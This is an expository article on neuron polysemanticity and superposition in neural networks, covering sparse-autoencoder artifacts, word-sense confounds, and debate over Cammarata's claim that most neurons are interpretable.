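They also measure how many neurons a model uses, not how many meanings each neuron has. The share equals the fraction of tokens on which a neuron is needed, averaged over neurons. A neuron with one meaning that matters on 20% of tokens contributes as much to this average as a neuron with two unrelated meanings that matter on 10% each. The fall from 37.9% to 21.5% could therefore reflect fewer meanings per neuron or rarer ones. It could even occur while neurons have more meanings each, because features that are rarely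 active together interfere less when they share a neuron. A rise in the number of active neurons is just as ambiguous, since a larger model may compute more features for each token.

Six of the 23 were mixture-of-experts models, whose layers divide the neurons into groups called experts and use a router to send each token to a few of them. The experts' neurons looked unusually selective, with their strongest activations falling on few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens that the router sent them. In two of the models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those two models therefore came from sorting the inputs. A neuron that responds to commas in French and to brackets in computer code would likewise appear to have one meaning if tested only on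 French. The number of meanings a researcher finds depends on the range of inputs, so a fair comparison between models of different widths must use the same range.

### Words with several senses

The scores that researchers use to detect polysemantic neurons can also be too high, because they may count a neuron for the written word "bank" as representing two concepts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* reports a test of how often this happens in nine language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. The test used 407 words with distinct senses and compared MLP activations between sentences in four conditions:

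| | Same sense | Different sense |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" for money, twice | "bank" for money and "bank" of a river |
| Different word | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

In all nine models, activations overlapped more when two sentences shared a word but not its sense than when they shared a sense but not the word. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine was 0.117 for sentences sharing only the word and 0.076 for those sharing only the sense. The models' MLP layers ranged from 3,072 to 28,672 neurons, so a roughly ninefold difference in width did not change the order. This would be expected if the neurons represent the word's spelling, since such a neuron would respond to both senses however wide the layer is.

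The effect weakens in later layers as the model determines which sense of a word applies. The excess overlap from shared words fell from 0.74 to 0.29 of the full range between the most and least similar conditions across the layers of GPT-2.

Among pairs of inputs that activated a neuron flagged as polysemantic, about 57% shared a word form instead of expressing two different concepts. This figure applies only to inputs containing words with several senses, so it does not mean that 57% of polysemantic neurons are misclassified. When the researchers corrected the scores of GPT-2's neurons for word form, they reclassified only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one middle layer and an average of 10.4% across all layers. The correction covers only the 50 neurons per word that detect its form most reliably, so the true proportion may be higher.

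The evidence that these neurons represent form rather than sense also has a weakness. Linear probes on neurons that respond alike to both senses of a word identified the word about 85% of the time and its sense only 42% of the time. But the researchers had chosen those neurons because they did not distinguish the senses, so low accuracy on sense was likely. In a better check, they identified form detectors from word identity alone and found that 67% of them did not distinguish senses.

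The researchers repeated the test on sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 with 32,000 and 128,000 latents. In each layer, between 18% and 32% of the active latents responded alike to both senses of a word, and the fourfold increase in size made almost no difference. However, the criterion is broad enough to include a latent in the smaller dictionary that was active on 47.5% of all inputs and responded alike to the senses of 232 different words, from "church" to "kick". The paper describes this latent as encoding word form, but a latent active on nearly half of all text could fail to distinguish senses because it responds to something other than word form.

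### Splitting, absorption and hedging

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, called latents, and uses only a few of them to represent each input's activations. Its width is the number of latents, which is usually several times the number of dimensions in the activations. A wider autoencoder can describe the same activations in finer detail, but its latents don't necessarily match the network's features one to one.

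One way latents fail to match features is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. A small dictionary might have a single latent for the months, while a larger one might have a latent for each month. The narrow latents are not polysemantic, but splitting means that the number of latents does not reliably indicate the number of features. Shi and colleagues warn that a sparse autoencoder can score well in the usual evaluations while splitting a feature in this way.

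Feature absorption causes a general latent to miss some of the inputs it should activate on. Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" along separate directions. A dictionary with one latent for each direction activates both whenever a text mentions a dog. It can activate just one if the dog latent adds both directions and the animal latent does not activate on dogs. If 10% of inputs mention an animal, including 2% that mention a dog, this lowers the average number of active latents per input from 0.12 to 0.10, and the reconstruction is still exact. Someone inspecting the animal latent would find that it activates on other animals but not on dogs, for no apparent reason.

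In feature hedging, a latent includes part of a second feature because the dictionary is too small to give that feature its own latent. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for "restaurant" but none for "menu", and 80% of the inputs about restaurants also mention a menu. If the restaurant latent includes none of the menu direction, the average squared error along that direction is 0.80 across the restaurant inputs. If it always adds the menu direction at a strength of 0.8, the error falls to 0.16. The restaurant latent then mixes two features because one predicts the other, much like constructive interference in the autoencoders trained on Wikipedia.

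### The rate-distortion theory

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* credits the study of absorption and hedging to Chanin and colleagues, in work from 2024 and 2025, and explains mixed latents with a single theory. The rate of a dictionary is the average number of active latents, and its distortion is the average squared error. Its polysemanticity is

P = average over latents of (1 − the largest squared cosine with any concept).

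A latent that points along one concept contributes 0, and a latent halfway between two orthogonal concepts contributes 0.5.

The theory assumes that concepts are either on or off, that their directions are orthogonal with length 1, and that each latent adds a plain sum of concepts. The squared error on an input is then just a count of the concepts that the dictionary omits or wrongly adds. If every latent stands for one concept, each correct active latent removes one unit of error, so as long as the dictionary adds nothing false,

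distortion + rate = average number of concepts present.

A latent that represents two concepts at once can do better because it removes two units of error but counts as only one active latent.

Suppose 20% of texts are both legal and formal, 5% are only legal, 5% are only formal, 30% are recipes and the remaining 40% are none of these. The table compares five dictionaries. In it, "legal + formal" is a joint latent for texts that are both.

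| Latents | Most that can be active | Average error | Average number active |
|---|---|---|---|
| formal; recipe | 2 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| legal + formal; recipe | 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| legal; formal; recipe | 2 | 0 | 0.80 |
| legal; formal; recipe | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| legal + formal; legal; formal; recipe | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |

The dictionaries with two latents are narrow because there are three concepts. The joint latent has a lower error and a lower rate than separate latents for "formal" and "recipe". The paper's formula gives it the lower error whenever "legal" and "formal" occur together more often than "formal" occurs without "legal". Here, those frequencies are 20% and 5%.

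The paper works out only narrow dictionaries in detail, but the same error count extends to wide ones. If only one latent can be active, a dictionary of single-concept latents has an error of 0.20 however many latents it has, because no single latent represents both "legal" and "formal". Four latents, including the joint latent for "legal" and "formal", bring the error to zero. An ordinary sparse autoencoder can implement this if it keeps only the largest latent value. On a text that is both legal and formal, a joint latent of length 1 has the value 1.41 and each separate latent has the value 1, so the autoencoder keeps the joint latent. On a text that is only legal, the joint latent has the value 0.71, which is less than the legal latent's value, so the autoencoder keeps the legal latent.

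Extra latents therefore do not remove the advantage of joint ones. They make room for joint latents alongside the separate ones. Allowing two active latents would let the separate latents reach zero error, but the joint latent would still need fewer active latents, 0.60 on average instead of 0.80. An L1 penalty on the latent values favours the joint latent too, because 1.41 is less than 1 + 1. Co-occurrence can thus produce polysemantic latents in a dictionary of any width, as long as the training limits or penalizes activity. (The measure P can hide this, because every additional clean latent lowers the average even if the joint one remains.)

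The paper uses "feature splitting" to describe a dictionary that has a joint latent for two concepts and a separate latent for only one of them. This is the "dog" and "animal" pattern above, which most of the literature would call absorption. Because the paper uses the term this way, its claim that splitting also occurs in narrow dictionaries does not conflict with the usual observation that larger dictionaries divide latents more finely.

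The paper's most general theorem holds without these simplifying assumptions. For a given error, requiring latents to be less polysemantic can never lower the smallest achievable rate, because a stricter requirement leaves fewer dictionaries to choose from. The same would be true of a requirement on any other quality. The theorem allows the increase in rate to be small or even zero, depending on how often concepts occur together and how tightly the number of active latents is limited.

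In an experiment with 20 artificial concepts, the researchers varied the limit on active latents from one to eight and the strength of a penalty on mixing. Sparse autoencoders that they pushed towards clean latents had higher error or a higher rate. The theory assumes that concept directions are orthogonal, but the 20 concepts lay in only six dimensions, so their directions could not all be orthogonal. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of co-occurrence from that of overlap already in the data.

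The researchers also used the theory to check nine common measures of interpretability on published sparse autoencoders for the language model Gemma. They compared pairs in which one autoencoder had a rate and an error no higher than the other's, and expected that one to be more polysemantic. A measure based on descriptions written and scored by a language model ordered 89% of these pairs the opposite way, compared with 50% expected by chance. The test assumes more than the theorem proves, because the theorem covers only the best dictionary for each budget of rate and error. A poorly trained dictionary can have a high rate, a high error and mixed latents all at once. The result is still a reason not to compare dictionaries of different sizes by a single score.

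### Telling the dictionary's faults from the network's

The theory shows why a polysemantic latent is not evidence of overlap in the network. The network is assumed to represent "legal" and "formal" in orthogonal directions, with a cosine of 0, but the joint latent has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them. The mixing arises in the dictionary because it has to describe the activations with few latents. This constraint does not apply to the network, whose next layer can read the two concepts separately.

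Neither clean nor mixed latents in a dictionary establish whether features overlap in the network. Five features in a two-dimensional layer must overlap, but a dictionary with five latents might still recover each direction separately. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders for this situation. Good evaluation scores are not decisive either. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

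Training different dictionaries on the same network helps to show why a latent mixes concepts. If the mixture disappears when the researcher allows more active latents, the sparsity limit was a likely cause. If it disappears when the researcher adds latents at the same limit, the dictionary was probably too narrow. The network's width cannot explain either difference, because the network's activations have not changed. The cause of a mixture that persists through all these changes remains unclear, because the training objective may favor combining concepts in every dictionary.

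The word-sense results for GPT-2 illustrate this ambiguity. They persist from 32,000 to 128,000 latents, so a shortage of latents is an unlikely explanation. GPT-2 may have a feature for the word "bank" that is separate from its two senses, in which case a latent for the word is accurate. Or the dictionaries may use one latent for the word because this keeps fewer latents active. A researcher would have to test the network directly to distinguish these possibilities, for instance by removing the latent's direction from the activations and checking whether the model loses information about the word, one of its senses or both senses.

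## Whether the concepts that share a neuron are related

The competing explanations for shared neurons imply different groupings of concepts. If the organisation of the data causes the sharing, concepts on the same neuron should be related. If a shortage of neurons causes it, a network performs best by combining concepts that rarely appear in the same input, whether or not they are otherwise related. If chance collisions at the start of training cause it, the groupings should be random. Nick Cammarata, who helped make polysemantic neurons well known, started a dispute in October 2026 by arguing that the concepts on them had mostly been related all along.

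### What counts as related

Two concepts can be related because they occur together, resemble each other, or require the same response from the network. A shared neuron helps distinguish between explanations of polysemanticity only if they make different predictions about whether that pair of concepts would share one.

| Pair | On the same input | Alike | Explanations that predict sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
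| December and Christmas | often | yes | input structure |
| Sports cars and minivans | rarely | yes | input structure and shortage of width |
| Marine biology and abstract algebra | rarely | no | shortage of width and chance |

Finding a neuron for both sports cars and minivans (the second row) is not evidence against packing. A photograph in a typical training set seldom shows both, so a network that was short of neurons could safely combine them. A network that grouped similar things could also combine them.

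The proportion of related pairs among concepts that share a neuron can help show whether a network assigns concepts to neurons arbitrarily. Suppose a network represents 1,000 concepts from 50 topics, with 20 concepts in each. If it assigned them arbitrarily, two concepts on the same neuron would come from the same topic about 2% of the time. A much higher proportion would be evidence against arbitrary assignment, as long as whoever judges the pairs does not count loosely connected concepts as related.

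### InceptionV1 retrained

Cammarata presents the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) as a "working hypothesis". It begins with InceptionV1, the image classifier in which Olah and colleagues found the neuron for cats and cars. Early researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural changes that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn, but kept its size and training images the same. In the new versions, 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

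This is a problem for the simplest form of both explanations, because neither the number of neurons nor the data had changed. Cammarata blames the old architecture, along with weak tools that made its later layers look worse than they were. Better tools cannot explain all of the improvement, because the original architecture still produced messy deep layers when Cammarata retrained it. The shortage-of-width explanation could still hold if the old architecture trained many neurons badly and so had fewer useful ones.

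Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. A large network had separate neurons for particular kinds of car, while a small one had a single neuron for many kinds. The small networks combined cars with other cars, whereas packing should have combined them with unrelated things as space ran out.

In a harsher test, Nick Cammarata cut layer 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch, according to 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an October 2026 report by a Chinese technology news site. No connection bypasses this layer, so everything the network uses has to pass through it. All ten neurons were interpretable, but they covered broader concepts than the original neurons. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten detectors for curves at particular angles.

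The cut to layer 3b is weaker evidence against packing than its size suggests. In the toy models, networks packed rare features but merged or dropped common ones. Curves appear in most photographs, so the toy models would also predict a few broad curve neurons in layer 3b. The 300-fold range of sizes is a better test because later layers represent rarer things, such as breeds of dog. Both results would be easier to interpret alongside the accuracy of each version, because a network with too few neurons can also lose information.

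Feature directions can overlap even when each neuron has one clear meaning. Suppose one neuron responds to cars, a second to low objects and a third to tall ones. A sports car activates the first two and a minivan the first and third, so the directions for the two vehicles are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.5. The layer has more neurons than kinds of car, and the directions overlap because both vehicles are cars.

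Single neurons may also miss some of what a layer represents. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders found additional curve detectors that filled gaps among the network's curve neurons, and split some polysemantic neurons into features with narrower meanings. By contrast, 雷峰网 reports that the autoencoders' features in Cammarata's experiments responded several times more broadly than the original neurons. The missing curve detectors need not imply packing, because angle is continuous. Two neurons tuned to neighbouring angles can jointly represent an angle between them, and an autoencoder could give that angle its own latent.

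### Cats, cars and dogs

Much of the early case that neurons combine concepts arbitrarily rested on two examples from InceptionV1, and Cammarata now interprets both differently. Neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces and car fronts because both contain a V shape, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). 雷峰网 adds that fox faces, flames and the water jets of a fireboat also excite the neuron, while balls, wheels and other round objects suppress it.

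On this account, the original feature visualizations were misleading. Because the training set contained so many cats and dogs, the search for images that excite the neuron tended to produce whiskers and fur. Cammarata's team constrained the search to follow the way real photographs activate the network, and also looked at what suppresses the neuron.

The most persuasive part of this evidence is that the neuron apparently also responds to flames and water jets. It is easy to find a shape that two given pictures share, but a V-shape detector should also respond to things that are neither cats nor cars. The V-shape interpretation does not yet account for the neuron's response to furry legs, which Olah and colleagues found. It would also be stronger if the neuron did not respond to cats and cars photographed from angles that show no V.

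The other example was a circuit, a group of connected neurons, that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a feature for cars appeared to spread into several dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature across neurons where it would not interfere, so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons. If so, the circuit lacks an essential part of superposition, which is that later neurons can recover the stored feature.

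According to 雷峰网, the team traced signals through the circuit and removed parts of it to see what changed. They concluded that the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, including cars seen from the front. The signal then passes to separate circuits for cars and dogs. Cammarata never saw another circuit that seemed to show a feature stored this way, and knows of no second published example. But reinterpreting two famous examples cannot establish how common arbitrary mixtures are, because that requires a count across many neurons.

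### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Some neurons respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata explains most of them by recursive generalization, in which a neuron adds meanings close to those it already has. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw it respond only to "iy" and "do it yourself" would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

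A chain of plausible steps is weak evidence on its own that two concepts are related. If every concept is closely related to 20 others, three steps can reach up to 8,000 concepts, so an observer could connect almost any two. In one of the essay's vision examples, as 雷峰网 retells it, a neuron's responses spread along such a chain from rapeseed flowers to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli.

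The order in which meanings appear during training is better evidence. If the neuron had responded to "do it yourself" before "diy", the explanation would fail. Cammarata reports watching neurons develop during training, including the least readable ones he could find in a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1, and says that they spread to adjacent concepts. A systematic test would record every new meaning in a random sample of neurons and count how many appeared in a neuron that had no related meaning already.

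Recursive generalization and incidental polysemanticity also lead to different predictions about whether a neuron's meanings are related. Random starting weights might determine the first meaning in both cases. In the toy autoencoder, they also determined the second meaning, so the two were unrelated, but in recursive generalization later meanings depend on earlier ones.

### One main job per sign

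Earlier attempts to interpret neurons in language models mostly failed. In 2023, an OpenAI project used GPT-4 to write short explanations of the neurons in GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons (1.7%), according to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, gave very different figures. Neurons in recent language models multiply two numbers, called the gate and the up value. The gate controls whether the neuron responds strongly, and the up value can be positive or negative, so a neuron can have strong activations of either sign. Cammarata examined each sign, or pole, separately and estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata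 describes the audit as preliminary and reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

If these judgements are sound, they count strongly against arbitrary packing. Even if every pole in the last group mixed unrelated concepts, 64% of the poles with more than one job would have related jobs, compared with 2% in the earlier example of arbitrary packing. But if the judge could find a connection between 70% of randomly chosen pairs, arbitrary packing would produce about the same figures. Researchers could measure how often the judge finds such connections by giving it pairs of jobs taken from different neurons.

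Counting poles separately can also hide packing. In the toy models, unrelated features often shared a dimension with opposite signs. If every neuron in a language model represented one such pair, each pole would represent a single feature even though the neuron represented two unrelated ones. A test of packing therefore also has to compare the two poles of each neuron.

It is also hard to decide whether a neuron has one job or two. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on this decision and on how many weak activations the auditor includes. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period. A tool also reported some unrelated jobs for this neuron, but the tool examined only the preceding text and so missed that the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher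 at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

The choice of threshold can change how many concepts an auditor finds in a neuron, even when everyone agrees on what the concepts are. Suppose a neuron activates at 1 on the 1% of tokens that contain its main concept and at 0.3 on another 5% that contain an unrelated one. An auditor who examines activations above half the maximum finds only the main concept, while one who examines the strongest 3% of activations finds both, with most of the examples belonging to the weaker concept. Cammarata mentions both kinds of threshold and is wary of applying a single standard to all neurons.

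Weak activations matter especially for a test of packing because interference tends to be weak, and an audit of only the strongest activations could miss it. About 97% of neurons in the samples that Cammarata examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small and that figure also refers to strong activations.

### How much the weak activations matter

In Goodfire's technical study *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges and colleagues tested whether Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, needs its weak activations. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero in the experts the model selected raised its loss by 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

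This justifies starting with strong activations, but the true share of neurons in use is larger. The procedure excluded a shared expert that processes every token. inneratom-ai found that when that expert's neurons are counted too, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule. Ranking all the active neurons together would reduce this to 12% for the same rise in loss. The number of neurons needed per token also increased with model size in the four families of dense models discussed earlier. A small average rise in loss could still hide a larger effect on a rare task.

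Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove each strong activation and which later neurons used it, then grouped activations with similar circuits into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Neurons with more than one mode had only a few. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

In the study, a mode is a group of activations with the same function, and similarity between the texts was a secondary question. The number of modes therefore does not directly measure whether a neuron's concepts are related. One neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Weather reports or the shared ending "-ado" could connect the two, so it is hard to tell whether this neuron reflects how the data is organised, how the words are spelled, or neither.

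The researchers also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, then tested the descriptions. With a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Another model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real activations with the simulated ones undid 73% of the reversible damage from removing the neuron. Agents also used the descriptions to write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

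These tests show that descriptions can predict when neurons activate, an advance on the figures from 2023. They are less informative about whether a neuron's concepts are related, because "cat faces or car fronts" could accurately describe a neuron that responds to two unrelated things. Random text is also an easy comparison. Suppose a neuron responds only to Colorado but its description is "American states", and 2% of random passages mention a state. In a test with equal numbers of activating and random passages, this description would be 99% accurate. Passages about other states would be a harder and more useful comparison.

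### Patterns in random directions

The top examples for a direction can look coherent even when the direction isn't special. Texts on the same topic tend to have similar activations, so the texts furthest along almost any direction often have a topic in common. This helps explain the earlier finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that top examples for random directions formed patterns about as often as those for trained neurons. An auditor who looked only at top examples could conclude that random directions also represent single concepts.

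Tigges and colleagues strengthen their study by including random directions as a baseline, because a neuron's own score is not enough to show that neurons are natural units. If random directions had as few modes as neurons, the tidy groupings would probably come from the data or the clustering method. If random directions had many more modes, that would be evidence that the network organises its computation along the neurons' axes.

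However, random directions are not a complete control for packing. Many of them combine activity from a large number of neurons, so even neurons that each represent two unrelated concepts could look unmixed by comparison. A better baseline would combine pairs of real neurons. Each pair should represent about two concepts if single neurons represent one, and about four if single neurons already represent two unrelated concepts.

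The choice of texts can be misleading as well. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found that explanations of neurons changed with the data set, so a neuron can seem to have one job simply because the sample contains only one of the things it responds to. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes this objection to the Goodfire studies and suggests testing them on less ordinary text:

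- patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself
- gibberish and tokens known to cause strange behaviour
- system prompts, and other documents that training gives special emphasis
- jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safeguards

Such texts matter beyond the score because an audit of common text would systematically miss the pairs of concepts that packing predicts. Under packing, the concepts that share a neuron rarely occur together, and one of them may hardly appear in an ordinary sample.

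### What a neuron adds to the stream

A neuron's role depends on its output as well as the inputs it responds to. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that an MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. If that vector represents a single concept, a neuron that responds to an odd mix of texts may still have a consistent effect.

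Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

This is evidence against one form of packing. Suppose two unrelated features share two neurons. Feature A gives both neurons an activation of 1, while feature B gives them activations of 1 and −1. Let a and b be the vectors that later layers read as A and B. If the first neuron's vector is (a + b)/2 and the second's is (a − b)/2, their combined output is a when only A is on and b when only B is on. Yet each neuron changes both concepts every time it is active. If such codes were common, the rate should have been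 far above 1%.

The result does not rule out neurons that have one effect but unrelated causes. In the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron promotes the word "John" both when a prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention "John". Passwords and Gospels are unrelated topics, so someone who looked only at the inputs might call this packing. The neuron's output suggests instead that it responds to both topics because the task requires the same word for both. The neurons that respond to "bank" in all its senses raise a similar problem.

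Facts in these models were still spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Individual neurons can therefore be readable even when the code is distributed. For example, a neuron for "car" and a neuron for "low" can together indicate a sports car.

### Small circuits of neurons

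If features were spread thinly over neurons, a simple task should need a very large number of neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using pairs such as "The parents are" and "The parent is". They selected the neurons that most affected the choice of verb and replaced the activations of all the others with averages. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that remains. If the preference is 5 in the full model, 0 with every neuron replaced and 4.5 with the selected neurons intact, faithfulness is 0.9.

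About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, counting a neuron twice if it was used at two positions in the sentence. Replacing only those neurons also removed nearly all of the preference. The circuits were about as small as ones built from the latents of sparse autoencoders.

Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons for two reasons. First, previous studies had used the MLP layer's output after its final matrix, where the coordinates have no special meaning. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, previous studies had estimated each neuron's effect less accurately, and the remaining gap closed when Arora and colleagues used a more accurate method. Some of the apparent mixing of concepts therefore came from measuring along the wrong axes, as in the example of two rotated features.

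In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons handled particular steps, such as finding the state, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

But finding a small circuit does not show that its neurons have only one function. A neuron that helps with plural subjects could also respond to something unrelated in computer code, and the agreement task would never show this. Under the packing explanation, these uses would interfere little because the two contexts rarely occur together. The test sentences also followed fixed templates, and replacing activations with averages preserves whatever the sentences have in common. It would help to combine the two methods by taking the neurons from one circuit, finding their other uses in varied text and judging whether those uses are related.

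Even a complete set of accurate neuron descriptions would not explain a whole model. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of leading models' internal processes, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Nanda called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the overall picture of interpretability. Cammarata agrees that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

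### Finer categories instead of cleaner neurons

If Cammarata is right, the structure of the input determines which concepts share a neuron, and the network's width determines how finely it divides them. Elhage and colleagues' toy models did something similar when they merged correlated features and lost the difference between them. The graph networks that gave triangles and squares nearly the same direction may also have been using one coarse category for both.

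Under this view, no fixed number of neurons would be enough for a layer. Suppose the training images contain 100 models of car. Ten neurons might divide them into sports cars, vans and other types, and 100 neurons might each represent one model. With 1,000, the network could have separate neurons for different views of each model. Extra neurons would still be useful, but they would narrow categories instead of separating unrelated concepts.

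Much of the sharing would then not be polysemantic in the strict sense, because a neuron that responds to many kinds of car is not responding to unrelated things. A wider layer could reduce the number of concepts per neuron without making any neuron less polysemantic, since there was little polysemanticity to remove. The 2 to 4% of poles that nobody understands would still matter to anyone trying to rule out a rare behaviour. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons with two poles each, so that share is roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

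The conclusion also applies only to neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical model near full capacity, but not in its MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that the stream needs more compression and that superposition in both places would create too much interference. Linsefors also doubts that error correction would be worthwhile, and notes that Bushnaq and colleagues' method found fewer active MLP components than there were neurons. A model could therefore have interpretable neurons that pass information through a residual stream in superposition.

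A more direct test of the claim about the data would be to retrain InceptionV1 several times at one size, changing only the random starting weights. If the claim is right, the same kinds of concept should share neurons in every copy. Researchers could also train networks on photographs altered so that, for example, cars usually appear beside cats. If cars and cats then began to share neurons, co-occurrence would be responsible. If cars still shared neurons mainly with other vehicles, similarity would be the better explanation.
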